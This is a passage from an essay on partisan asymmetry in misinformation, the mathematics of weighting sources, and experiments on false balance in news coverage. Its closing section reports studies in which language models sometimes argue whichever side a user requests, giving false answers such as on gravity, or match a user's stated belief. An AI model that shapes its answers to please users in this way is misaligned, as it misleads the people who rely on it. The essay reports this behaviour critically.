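The researchers then measured the tone of more than 500,000 headlines from 2016 to 2019. Centrist and pro-Democratic mainstream outlets wrote more negatively about Republican politicians than about Democratic ones, while pro-Republican mainstream outlets were equally negative about both. Only pro-Republican fake news sites were consistently harsher on Democrats. In the Brookings article *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*, three of the researchers conclude that Democrats could find material against their opponents in ordinary newspapers, while Republicans had to go to less reliable sites for it.

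They add that this doesn't establish a liberal bias in the mainstream media, since the Trump presidency may have given reporters more bad news about Republicans to report. The experiment by Calianos and colleagues also raises doubts about whether hostility causes the sharing. Supply may partly result from demand, and Garrett and Bond could not rule out that conservative outlets produce misleading stories because their audiences want them.

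False stories could spread because they bring politicians and publishers attention, donations or status. The evidence that ordinary users are rewarded for sharing them is mixed. *Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth online* (2024) combined three surveys of 3,038 people with more than 26,000 tweets. People expected sharing true news to help their reputation more than sharing false news, and on Twitter true headlines that suited a user's party got more approval than false ones. Mosleh and colleagues, however, found slightly more engagement for links to the worst outlets, but this was also true on left-leaning platforms, so it can't explain a gap between left and right.

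The rewards for leaders may differ more. Garrett and Bond suspect that part of the imbalance in 2019 came from Trump's readiness to promote falsehoods that helped him. If a party's most popular figure does this and keeps winning its primaries, its other politicians have a reason to copy him. This would fit Greene's finding that Republican members of Congress from every intake shared more low-quality links in 2021 than in 2018. But none of these studies measured what the politicians gained, so this explanation has the least direct evidence.

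**Position of the losing side.** Amini, Bayiz and colleagues (2025), in *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation*, built a mathematical model in which two political camps compete for public opinion. Each camp controls half of ten news sources, and 500 simulated people form opinions by listening to the sources and to one another. In every round, each source publishes either a true story (*a* = 1) or a false one (*a* = 0). Its credibility *c*, which starts at 1, then changes:

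$$c_{t+1} = \lambda c_t + (1-\lambda)a_t$$

Here *λ* measures how long the public remembers. If it is 0.9, one false story lowers a perfect score to 0.9, and the next true story raises it only to 0.91. With the paper's standard settings, a story's pull on a reader is

$$e^{-5r(1+a)[1+(2-c-a)(1-s)]}$$

where *r* is the distance between the source's opinion and the reader's, and *s* is the reader's susceptibility, from 0 for a complete sceptic to 1 for someone who ignores accuracy. For a source with perfect credibility at a distance of 0.2, a true story has a pull of 0.14 on any reader. A false story also has a pull of 0.14 on the sceptic, but 0.37 on the most susceptible reader.

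In the model, when both camps start with equal support, the most partisan sources on each side publish most of the misinformation. If one camp starts out less popular, it uses more misinformation than its rival and keeps a smaller but loyal following. The model also produces an arms race, in which one camp's best response to more misinformation from the other is to publish more itself.

Some of this follows directly from the assumptions, under which, for any reader, a false story never has less immediate influence than a true one from the same source. The only drawback of lying is therefore lower credibility later. Amini and colleagues suggest that asymmetry could also arise because one camp plans more rationally than the other, and they call for empirical studies before anyone draws firm conclusions.

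### Which evidence separates them

Fixed psychological differences between people probably don't explain the whole gap. The percentage of Republican politicians' links that went to untrustworthy sites more than doubled between 2016–2018 and 2020–2022, and personalities don't change that fast. International comparisons also suggest this, since mainstream conservatives in Germany and Britain share very few such links. A psychological difference could still help explain what the radical right shares, or determine who responds when leaders and outlets start to supply falsehoods.

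The mixture of claims in Garrett and Bond's study strongly supports the supply explanation, as does Grinberg and colleagues' finding that liberals and conservatives shared fake news sources that suited their politics at similar rates once they had seen them. But the explanation can't easily account for Zhu and Pechmann's experiments. It also suggests that the gap should have narrowed after Joe Biden took office, when mainstream reporters had a Democratic government to scrutinize, yet among members of Congress the gap was wider in 2021 than before. That is a weak test, because the aftermath of the 2020 election also gave reporters plenty of bad news about Republicans.

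The losing-side model predicts a wider gap after a defeat. *Searching for General Model of Conspiracy Theories*, a survey study of COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs, also reports from earlier work that election losers tend to believe conspiracy theories more than winners do. But Republican politicians already shared far more low-quality links than Democrats in 2017 and 2018, when their party held the presidency and both houses of Congress. *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not* (2018) found that conservatives were still more credulous about hazards after winning power, although this credulity explained little of the variation in people's politics. There is also no sign of the arms race, since the Democrats' percentage stayed at 0.4% while the Republicans' rose. Elections test the model only roughly, because its "less popular" camp is the one with fewer supporters, which is not always the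 one out of office.

The most plausible explanation combines the supply of low-quality sources, the behaviour of leaders, and a smaller difference between people on each side that shows up mainly when politics feels like a contest. If that is right, the gap will probably last while the American right's most popular politicians and outlets keep promoting weak sources, but it could shrink within a few years if they stopped. Engagement with low-quality sites on Facebook has already fallen abruptly twice, when groups of such sites disappeared. The evidence doesn't rule out the left having the larger problem in future, so a measurement from 2019 or 2021 is a poor basis for a permanent rule about either side.

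## The mathematics of equal weight, and arguments for hearing weak sources

Even if we knew exactly how accurate each source was, we would still have to decide how much influence to give it. Economists have solved this problem for simple factual questions, and their solution makes it possible to calculate how much accuracy is lost by giving every source equal weight.

### The best weights for independent sources

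Suppose several sources each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a carbon tax reduced emissions, and source *i* is right with probability *pᵢ*. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best way to combine the judgements of people who share a goal but differ in ability. The solution is a weighted vote in which each person's weight is

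$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof. It assumes that the sources make their errors independently, that yes and no are equally likely at the outset, and that whoever combines the answers knows how accurate each source is.

The formula comes from comparing how probable the sources' answers would be if the truth were yes and if it were no. Suppose source 1 answers yes, and sources 2 and 3 answer no. If the truth is yes, the probability of these answers is *p₁*(1 − *p₂*)(1 − *p₃*). If the truth is no, it is (1 − *p₁*)*p₂p₃*. Dividing the first by the second gives

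$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\cdot\frac{1-p_2}{p_2}\cdot\frac{1-p_3}{p_3}$$

Yes is the more likely answer if this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into *w₁* − *w₂* − *w₃*, so yes is more likely when *w₁* is greater than *w₂* + *w₃*.

Now suppose the three sources have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the two weaker sources can never outvote the best one, and the best rule is simply to follow it. That rule gives the right answer 90% of the time. If each source has one vote instead, the majority is right in three situations:

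| Who is right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three sources | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 |
| The best source and one weaker source | 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432 |
| Only the two weaker sources | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 |
| **Total** | **0.792** |

Equal weight therefore lowers accuracy from 90% to 79.2% and more than doubles the number of errors.

Equal weight does no harm when sources are about equally good, but it greatly reduces accuracy when one is much better than the rest. If the best source's accuracy is *p* and the others stay at 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.36 + 0.48*p*, which equals *p* when *p* is about 0.69. Below that, the majority does better than the best source. At 0.65, for example, the majority is right 67.2% of the time.

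Weak sources still add some information, because any source that is right more than half the time has a positive weight. If six independent sources with an accuracy of 0.6 all contradict the source with an accuracy of 0.9, their combined weight is 2.43 and the best source is probably wrong. A source that is right exactly half the time has a weight of zero. One that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its answer is evidence for the opposite. (This works only for yes-or-no questions. Knowing that an emissions figure is false doesn't reveal the true figure.)

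Source ratings do not give the accuracies that the formula requires. A NewsGuard score of 60 does not mean that an outlet is right 60% of the time. An outlet that gets nearly all its routine facts right may also do little better than chance on a disputed question.

### Shared errors and short track records

Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption about the sources and the question. News outlets are often not independent, because they copy one another and rely on the same agencies and officials. If one of the two weaker sources copies the other, they always agree and win every majority vote, so the majority is right only 60% of the time instead of 79.2%. Giving each outlet an equal vote therefore rewards a political side for publishing the same story on many websites.

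Accuracy is also hard to estimate from a short record. If a fact-checker checks three of an outlet's claims and finds them all correct, the outlet's estimated accuracy is 100% and its weight is infinite. Berend and Kontorovich show that when accuracies must be estimated like this, no single rule is best for every set of true accuracies. For short records they analyse a more cautious weight, which is the share of correct answers minus one half.

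This cautious rule gives no source a weight above 0.5, so one lucky streak can't decide everything. But the rule can't make full use of an excellent source. If the estimates are exactly right, a source with an accuracy of 0.99 has a weight of 0.49 and loses to two sources with accuracies of 0.8, whose weights add up to 0.6. Under the logarithmic formula, the more accurate source would win by 4.6 to 2.8.

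### How one rule gives unequal results

A filter can treat both political sides identically and still give each of them grounds for complaint. Suppose 20% of side A's items are false, compared with 5% of side B's. A detector catches 80% of the false items and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, whichever side they come from. For 1,000 items from each side, the average results are:

| | Side A | Side B |
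|---|---|---|
| False items | 200 | 50 |
| False items flagged | 160 | 40 |
| True items flagged | 40 | 47.5 |
| Share of all items flagged | 20% | 8.75% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 46% |

Side A can complain that the detector flags its items more than twice as often. Side B can complain that most of the flags on its items are wrong. Both complaints are accurate, and both follow from the difference in base rates. Rearranging Chouldechova's formula shows why:

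$$\frac{PPV}{1-PPV} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-FNR}{FPR}$$

Here *p* is a side's base rate and *PPV* is the share of flags that are correct. The last fraction, the share of false items caught divided by the share of true items flagged, is 0.80/0.05 = 16 for both sides. Multiplying it by side A's base-rate odds of 1 to 4 gives odds of 4 to 1 that a flag is correct. Side B's base-rate odds are 1 to 19, so the odds that a flag is correct are 16 to 19.

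In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) studied software that predicts whether defendants will commit further crimes. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that one such program was biased against Black defendants because it wrongly labelled them high-risk more often. The company that made the program replied that its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants with the same label. Both statements could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

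*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for systems that produce probabilities instead of flags. Applied to news, its first requirement is calibration, which means, for example, that 30% of the items with a 30% score on each side should be false. The average score of false items must also be the same on both sides, and so must the average score of true items.

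A short calculation shows why these requirements conflict. If the scores are calibrated, a side's average score equals its base rate *p*. Let *a* be the average score of its false items and *b* that of its true ones. Then *p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and so

$$b = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-a)$$

If *a* is 0.6 on both sides, true items have an average score of 0.10 on side A and 0.02 on side B. The two sides can have the same *a* and the same *b* only if their base rates are equal or the detector is perfect.

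So unequal flag rates don't prove that a detector is biased, but they don't prove that the sides differ either. Suppose only 5% of items are false on each side, and the detector wrongly flags about 17% of side A's true items. It would still flag 20% of side A's items and 8.75% of side B's. Checking the flagged items by hand would distinguish the two cases, because 80% of the flags on side A are correct in the original example and only 20% are in this one. Flag counts can also understate a real gap. In the original example, side A has four times as many false items as side B but only 2.3 times as many flags.

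A developer could equalise the totals by cancelling side A's flags at random until 87.5 remained. The detector would then catch 70 of side A's false items instead of 160, and side A's own readers would probably see most of the extra falsehoods.

A side's base rate is an average, so applying it to individual outlets can be very unfair. Suppose side A has ten outlets of equal size, and 80% of items are false in two of them and 5% in the other eight. The average is 20%, but those eight outlets are as reliable as side B. Marking down everything from side A would penalise them for the other two's errors, so any weight should depend on the outlet's own record or, better still, on the evidence for the particular claim.

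### The case for hearing weak sources

A system can read a source and check its important claims without repeating them as credible. Reading and checking are worthwhile whenever there is a reasonable chance of learning something, but repeating a claim as credible requires evidence that it is probably true.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for hearing unpopular opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). A silenced opinion may be true, and anyone who silences it assumes they cannot be wrong. A mostly false opinion may contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is completely true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. Mill also wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, which is a reason to read partisan outlets directly rather than rely on their opponents'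 summaries.

Leaving a source out of an answer is much milder than the silencing Mill had in mind, since readers can still find the source elsewhere. He also accepted that people must act on opinions that may be wrong, and thought this reasonable if the opinions had survived open criticism. By that standard, a developer may use source ratings as long as others can challenge them and the system still looks at the evidence behind the challenge. Mill's argument strongly supports consulting weak sources, but it doesn't justify repeating a claim as credible after it has failed a check, because readers learn from an error only if they see what is wrong with it.

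**Errors shared by respected outlets.** If three outlets with accuracies of 0.9 agree, and their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 729 to 1. If all three rewrote the same agency report, the odds are only 9 to 1. A system that still treats them as independent would need 17 independent sources with an accuracy of 0.6 to disagree before it changed its answer, when six should be enough. Dan Williams argues that colleagues who share the same politics can create the same problem in respectable institutions.

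A weak source is valuable here if its errors have different causes from those of the respected outlets. One dissenting source with an accuracy of 0.6 lowers the odds that the respected outlets are right from 9:1 to 6:1, or from 90% to about 86%. That may be a good reason to recheck an important claim, but the respected outlets are still probably right.

**Mistaken ratings.** In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, a developer might follow only the source that a rater considers best. If the rater picks the wrong one, the system is right only 60% of the time, while equal votes are right 79.2% of the time however the sources are rated. The rater has to identify the best source more than 64% of the time to beat equal votes.

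Some theoretical work suggests that source ratings need not be very precise. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) concluded that weighting votes can make up for almost any pattern of incompetence among the voters, even when the weights contain random errors. But critics of source ratings complain of errors that all favour the same side, and random errors are a poor model of those.

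Raters can produce one-sided errors without intending to. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate an expert's competence by how often they expect to agree with the expert. Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time. A source that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will agree with the rater on 74% of questions. A source that shares all the rater's opinions is right only 80% of the time but will agree on every question, so the rater will prefer the worse source. This is a good reason to keep reading low-rated outlets and checking a sample of their claims, since mistaken ratings would otherwise go undetected. If the checks go well, the outlet deserves a higher rating, which makes its claims more credible.

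Readers who ignore marginal outlets can also learn of true stories late, because those outlets sometimes report them first. In October 2007 the National Enquirer, a supermarket tabloid, reported that John Edwards, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, was having an affair. He denied it, and most large newspapers did not cover the story until he admitted the affair in August 2008.

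Famous scoops are a biased sample because people remember them and forget the false stories. If one in ten of an outlet's exclusive stories is true, an editor can find one important story early by checking all ten, but would publish nine falsehoods by repeating them all. The system should therefore treat an exclusive story as a lead. Documents or independent confirmation can make the story credible, and the system can then cite that evidence as well.

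People may stop using a system that never shows them an outlet they trust, and its accuracy then doesn't help them. *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust* (Millar, 2023) cites a 2020 survey in which 92% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans had at least a good amount of trust in medical experts on COVID-19. It also describes an experiment in which people read a strong argument on one side of a policy question and a weak one on the other. Without party labels, they moved toward the stronger argument. When they learned that their own party's members of Congress supported the weaker side, they moved toward that side instead.

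If the messenger matters this much, a system should prefer, among equally accurate sources, the ones sceptical readers trust. It should also consult the outlets those readers use, so that it can answer the claims they have heard. But it should not repeat false claims to keep their trust, because it would then be misinforming people who trust it.

### Whether one side can be right about everything

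In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, Joshi (2020) argues that committed partisans should doubt that their side is right on every disputed issue. He lists nine propositions on subjects such as abortion, carbon taxes, gun control and the minimum wage. These are largely *orthogonal*, meaning that a position on one does not commit anyone to a position on the others. Americans' answers are nevertheless correlated. In a survey of 406 people that he cites, a single left-right factor accounted for 44.2% of the variation.

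Joshi compares this with a difficult physics test. Physicists' answers would cluster around the truth, while other people's wrong answers would be scattered. Americans' political opinions form two clusters, so if one side is right on all nine issues, the other is wrong on all nine, far worse than it would do by guessing. Joshi calls such a group "anti-reliable". One mistaken premise can make someone wrong about many related questions, as when an engineer uses the wrong figure for the moon's gravity. It is harder to explain why millions of people would be reliably wrong about unrelated questions.

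To the suggestion that one side could be wrong because it distrusts experts, Joshi replies that conservatives' economic views are often closer to economists' views than liberals' are, and that both sides misread data when the correct reading would contradict their politics. He adds that politically uniform research groups can accept conclusions on too little evidence, so some distrust of experts may be reasonable.

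He thinks a more promising explanation comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that conservatives respond more than liberals to concerns about loyalty, authority and sanctity. Conservatives could be reliably wrong on the disputed issues if those concerns lead people away from moral truth, but liberals could be the ones who are reliably wrong if the concerns reveal it. Either side would need a separate argument to show which is true.

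In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden uses a simple model to argue that belonging to a cluster is an encouraging sign. In the model, independent thinkers are right more than half the time on each question, and everyone else copies all the answers of a randomly chosen leader. With ten questions and an accuracy of 0.6, an independent thinker's chance of getting every answer right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the fully correct set of answers is more common among independent thinkers than any other set, so they form a cluster around the truth. The other clusters consist of people who copied someone.

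If there are two clusters and nothing else distinguishes them, a person at the centre of either has about a 50% chance of being right about everything. But on any question that divides the clusters, confidence falls from 60% to about 50%. Hedden accepts that the model is unrealistic in many ways, and that direct evidence on a question can justify much more confidence. The model also shows why the size of a political group is poor evidence, because a million people who copy one leader provide no more evidence than the leader does.

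Joshi's argument is weaker for factual claims than for whole political programmes, because a shared source can make people wrong about several unrelated facts at once. Millar attributes conservatives' false beliefs about climate change, COVID-19 and the 2020 election to trust in the same prominent politicians and commentators. One side can therefore hold more false beliefs overall and still be right on several disputed issues, so a system should not use a side's average reliability to decide who is right about a particular issue, such as the minimum wage.

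If a system's answers match one party's position on every disputed issue, its developers have a reason to look for bias in the sources or in how the system combines them. They should not change some answers just to create a balance. Joshi similarly argues that it would be irrational for a person to switch four or five beliefs just to become more moderate. He recommends looking for the other side's best evidence, and a system can do this for every question, including for users who would never do it themselves.

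### Trusting people on one's own side

Rini (2017) argues in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* that giving more credence to members of one's own party is sometimes consistent with good reasoning. As Millar explains the argument, party membership is evidence of a person's values. When a voter learns that someone belongs to her party, she learns that this person tends to get moral questions right, by her own standards, and probably shares her sense of which facts are politically important.

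Other philosophers have extended the argument to questions of fact. Neil Levy points out that many apparently factual questions involve values, and that people who share a voter's interests are less likely to deceive her. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) adds that people in similar social positions can have knowledge that outsiders lack. For example, a legislator from a working-class community may understand better than a distant expert how a policy would affect people there.

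The philosopher Alex Worsnip objects that someone who is good at judging which claims would be important if true may still be bad at judging which are true. Millar concludes that shared politics deserves some weight, but less than competence does on technical questions. Even a conservative who thinks the immunologist Anthony Fauci is biased knows that he has relevant training and that the television host Tucker Carlson does not. Millar also doubts that Fauci would lie in public to harm Republicans, since the lie would mislead Democrats too.

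In *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, Woodard questions whether party membership shows that people independently share values. She cites a study of cases in which people's position on an issue no longer matched their party's. People changed their position in 53% of these cases and their party in only 28%. If people take their values from the party, they can't treat its leaders as better-informed versions of themselves.

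Rini's defence applies to an individual with particular values and does not transfer easily to a system that serves everyone. A system that trusted each user's own party would give Republicans and Democrats different answers about whether the same vaccine is safe. At least one group would get a worse answer, and users would lose a chance to discover that their party was wrong. Rini herself argues that solving the problem of fake news will require changing institutions such as social media platforms as well as individual habits.

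Her argument does show why a shared system needs sources from several political sides. Outlets are often good evidence of what their readers value and which consequences worry them. If the question is about a carbon tax, for example, a conservative local paper might discuss the cost of fuel for rural households when national newspapers have ignored it. The system should include that cost in its answer, use the most accurate figures it can find, and let readers decide how much the cost matters.

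## Experiments on presenting two sides as equal

A system that draws on sources from several political sides still has to decide how to present them together. Newspaper reporters have traditionally quoted credible people on both sides of a dispute and given them roughly equal attention. This norm of balance protects reporters from accusations of partisanship. It also saves time, because a reporter on deadline who can't check a scientific claim can quote a critic of it instead. But if the evidence strongly favours one side, equal treatment creates false balance, and researchers have tested how that affects readers.

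### Climate coverage and the norm of balance

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) measured how often the norm of balance led newspapers to present two sides as equal. They sampled 636 articles, every sixth news story about global warming in the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal from 1988 to 2002. Of the 340 they scored on the causes of warming, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to human activity and to purely natural causes. Another 35.29% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists thought.

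In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised human activity. From 1990, when a small group of sceptics became prominent in the news, balanced stories were the most common, even though the scientific evidence was getting stronger. Boykoff and Boykoff blame journalists' routines for this rather than their politics.

They also scored 367 articles on what governments should do, and counted 78.20% as balanced between cautious, voluntary steps and urgent, mandatory ones. They treated this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate and mandatory action. *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on John Fleck's blog Inkstain, objects that this confuses what science has found with what people should do about it. By 2008 Max Boykoff was drawing that distinction himself, and described whether climate change is a "serious threat" as a judgement call open to legitimate debate. The objection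 is right, so only the 52.65% figure is good evidence of false balance.

A count of articles also cannot show that readers were misled. An earlier post on the same blog, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), pointed out that surveys had repeatedly found most Americans already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate.

Newspaper coverage of climate change has changed since then. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly, Max Boykoff and colleagues (2021) examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles on the causes of climate change, 90% represented the science accurately, about 6% were falsely balanced and about 4% dismissed or played down the human contribution. The researchers conclude that it is time to stop making blanket statements that balanced coverage dominates.

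Accuracy did vary with politics. It was 95% at the left-leaning Guardian and 97% at the Toronto Star, but only about 71% at Canada's National Post and 73% at Britain's Daily Mail, which both lean right. False balance was not the main problem at those two papers, since each ran about twice as many articles dismissing the human contribution as balanced ones. (These figures include letters and opinion pieces, which the 2004 study left out.)

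### What readers conclude from balanced articles

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. One presented claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one only claims against it, one only claims for it, and one was about something else. Although scientists have thoroughly discredited the link, readers of the article with both sides were less certain that vaccines did not cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided.

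A balanced article may even do more harm than a one-sided false one. According to *Tipping the scales on false balance* (2013), a blog post about Dixon and Clarke's research, people who read the balanced article had less confidence in vaccine safety than people who read only claims for a link between vaccines and autism. Readers might dismiss a one-sided article as propaganda but take a balanced one as evidence that scientists disagree. The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

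*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change in which reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree. This happened even when the article also presented the consensus view, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference. Removing unqualified guests from a debate might therefore not prevent the effect.

An authority can also create doubt without quoting an opponent. CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes an experiment with 2,989 American adults, based on the website of the CDC, the US public health agency. One group read the agency's earlier statement that vaccines do not cause autism, another read a revised version claiming that studies had not ruled out that they do, and a third read neither. People who read the revision judged vaccines riskier. The revision also accused health authorities of ignoring studies,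 so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of expressing uncertainty.

### Telling readers where most experts stand

Weight-of-evidence reporting is the best-known remedy. The reporter still quotes both sides but also tells readers which view most of the evidence and most experts support. This worked to some extent in Imundo and Rapp's experiments. Rapp's university, Northwestern (2022), reports that emphasising the consensus led readers to give less weight to people who deny climate change.

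Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, set a harder test by giving readers exact figures. He used a panel of economists from leading American universities, who vote each month on a policy statement. Each of 393 participants saw one statement and the panel's votes. Some also read two short comments, and knew that Koehler had chosen one from an economist who agreed with the statement and one from an economist who disagreed.

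| Statement, in brief | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random panellists share a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

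The chance in the last column is calculated from the votes. For the carbon tax, it is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 0.87. Koehler asked participants to estimate this chance, to rate how far the panel agreed, and to predict how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement.

On the carbon tax and taxi fares, people who read the two comments saw much less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the votes. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On automation and the minimum wage, the comments made little difference. The effect was weakest for the prediction about 20 more economists, and was not statistically significant there by itself. Perhaps people could still use the figures when a question called for a number, but were left with a general impression of disagreement.

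Koehler had found a similar effect with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given a film positive, mixed or negative reviews, then guessed its overall score out of 100. If they also read extracts from the best and worst reviews, their guesses for well-reviewed films fell by 1.6 to 4.9 points, depending on the version of the experiment. The fall was largest when participants had to rate each extract first, so quotations may mislead people more when they get more attention than the figures.

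Even precise figures therefore don't remove the effect. We can't tell from Koehler's experiments how much the figures reduce it, because every participant saw them. Earlier studies that he reviews found that weight-of-evidence statements weaken the effect of false balance. In one, figures worked better alongside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

He suggests several reasons why the figures aren't enough. One is that people make too little allowance for how an example was selected, even when they know how it was done. In an older experiment, people who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard drew conclusions about prison guards in general, although they knew the researchers had picked him for his cruelty. Another is that two opposing comments may lead readers to think of the experts as two camps and to shift their estimates of expert opinion toward an even split.

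Another possible remedy is to let the number of speakers reflect the evidence. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this with mock television debates about a vaccine against an invented disease. Across three experiments with 887 participants, the debates had either three advocates of the vaccine and three opponents, or five advocates and one opponent. The researchers found no evidence that outnumbering the opponent helped, even when all the guests spoke. A short explanation of false balance before the debate did reduce the harm to people's attitudes, at least among university students.

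Even if an article applies due weight by giving a minority view only a sixth of its space, readers may not infer that few experts hold that view. The article should say so directly.

### Policy disputes and divided experts

Nearly all these experiments used questions on which experts largely agreed. Koehler's results for the minimum wage suggest that quoting both sides does little harm when experts are divided, because readers correctly conclude that the experts disagree. The experiments therefore don't justify a system that suppresses one side of every dispute to avoid false balance.

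Counts of experts can also hide disagreements about values. One economist among the 4% who disagreed with the statement on taxi fares called the policy probably good, but objected that efficiency is not the same as welfare and that some people would lose. Readers who saw only the percentages would have missed this objection.

The experiments on false balance don't test answers in which a system states the weight of the evidence for only the factual parts of a question, so we don't know whether readers of such answers distinguish facts from values. Someone who reads that experts agree on the cost of a carbon tax might infer that the experts also agree on whether to have one.

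The experiments also provide little evidence about committed partisans. Koehler chose films without titles and economic questions that few people feel strongly about, and he leaves open how false balance affects people who already have firm opinions. They might dismiss an expert on the other side more easily, or seize on a lone dissenter who agrees with them. Schmid and colleagues likewise did not recruit people who reject vaccines. The effect of false balance on a politically divided audience could be smaller or larger than in these studies.

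### Live disputes presented as settled

Writers can also make the opposite mistake of presenting a real dispute as settled. Boykoff and Boykoff came close to this when they treated mandatory action on climate change as a scientific finding. The political scientist Roger Pielke argues in *Climate journalism is broken* that their idea did lasting damage. He says journalists first used it to exclude people who denied basic climate science, and then any expert who departed from a preferred story.

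Pielke's main evidence is a study by Marie-Elodie Perga and colleagues of 51,230 climate papers from 2020. Only about 2% of them got more than 20 media mentions. Among the 100 natural science papers with the most coverage, 56% reported the speed or size of climate-driven changes across continents or the whole world, compared with 4% of a random selection. Research on economics, energy and technology got relatively little attention, although much of it bears on what to do about climate change.

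This shows that journalists cover an unrepresentative selection of research, not that they leave out experts who disagree. But McAllister and colleagues' 90% figure doesn't refute Pielke, because they scored articles only on the causes of climate change. An article could describe the human contribution correctly, present one contested forecast as the view of all scientists, and still count as accurate.

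One of Koehler's film experiments suggests that leaving out disagreement misleads people too. Some participants read extracts from two similar, typical reviews instead of the best and worst. They later rated the critics' agreement across all the films at 4.48 on average, compared with 3.63 among people who saw only the counts and 2.53 among people who read opposing reviews. Half of the films had divided the critics, so two similar quotations can inflate apparent agreement much as two opposing ones can reduce it. An article on the minimum wage that quoted only economists who expect job losses would probably mislead readers about as badly as a falsely balanced article on vaccines.

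### Language models and sceptical users

Chatbots might create false balance to please their users. If someone doubts that vaccines are safe, for example, a chatbot might stop stating the evidence firmly and present safety as one opinion among several. Cheon (2026) tested this in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* with three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

The prompts covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about an established finding, such as whether human activity is the main cause of warming since 1950, and others asserted a common myth as the user's own view. Cheon kept the question the same and varied the user's attitude from neutral to concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. With different wordings and slants, this produced 135,000 answers. Cheon then measured how often the answers used language that asserted the consensus,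 hedged, or presented two comparable sides.

None of the models shifted to false balance. On climate change, Llama's score for assertive language rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one. Qwen's rose by 0.054, with a softer tone, and Mistral's hardly changed. A judge who compared pairs of Llama's answers found the one to the sceptic more assertive 63.6% of the time, so the change went beyond stock phrases.

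Strong scepticism made Llama's rebuttals of climate myths more assertive, by 0.133, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths less assertive, by 0.050. Llama also stated established facts less firmly in climate change conversations with five turns of growing scepticism, though this test used few questions. Mistral's steadiness may have been accidental. A simple classifier could perfectly distinguish neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones using the internal activity of Llama or Qwen, but was right only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon infers that Mistral largely failed to register the user's doubt. These models are much smaller than the leading chatbots, which may behave differently.

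In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including larger ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They gave the models 160 prompts on ten topics and collected 14,400 answers. Noncommittal answers made up at most 11% of the total for any topic, model or setting, and were most noticeable on abortion and LGBT rights. But the prompts required a yes or no, which must have discouraged balanced answers even where they would have been appropriate.

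Models more often failed by arguing whichever side the user requested. Some prompts told the model to focus on reasons that supported the user's belief, and others on reasons that challenged it. The researchers paired the prompts so that a model that ignored these instructions would give the requested answer half the time. The models gave the requested answer 68% of the time when asked whether gravity makes objects fall. That answer was false in half of these prompts, so the models must have given the false answer in at least 36% of that half. When users merely stated a belief, the models' answers matched it 43% to 57% of the time, depending on the topic.

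Neither study asked the models to write from retrieved articles, which could also produce false balance. If a search returns ten articles that accept an established finding and ten that reject it, a model that summarises them faithfully will reproduce the even split. Adding a sentence about the scientific consensus should help, but Koehler's results suggest that some readers will still think the experts are more divided than they are.

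## Wikipedia and Grokipedia compared

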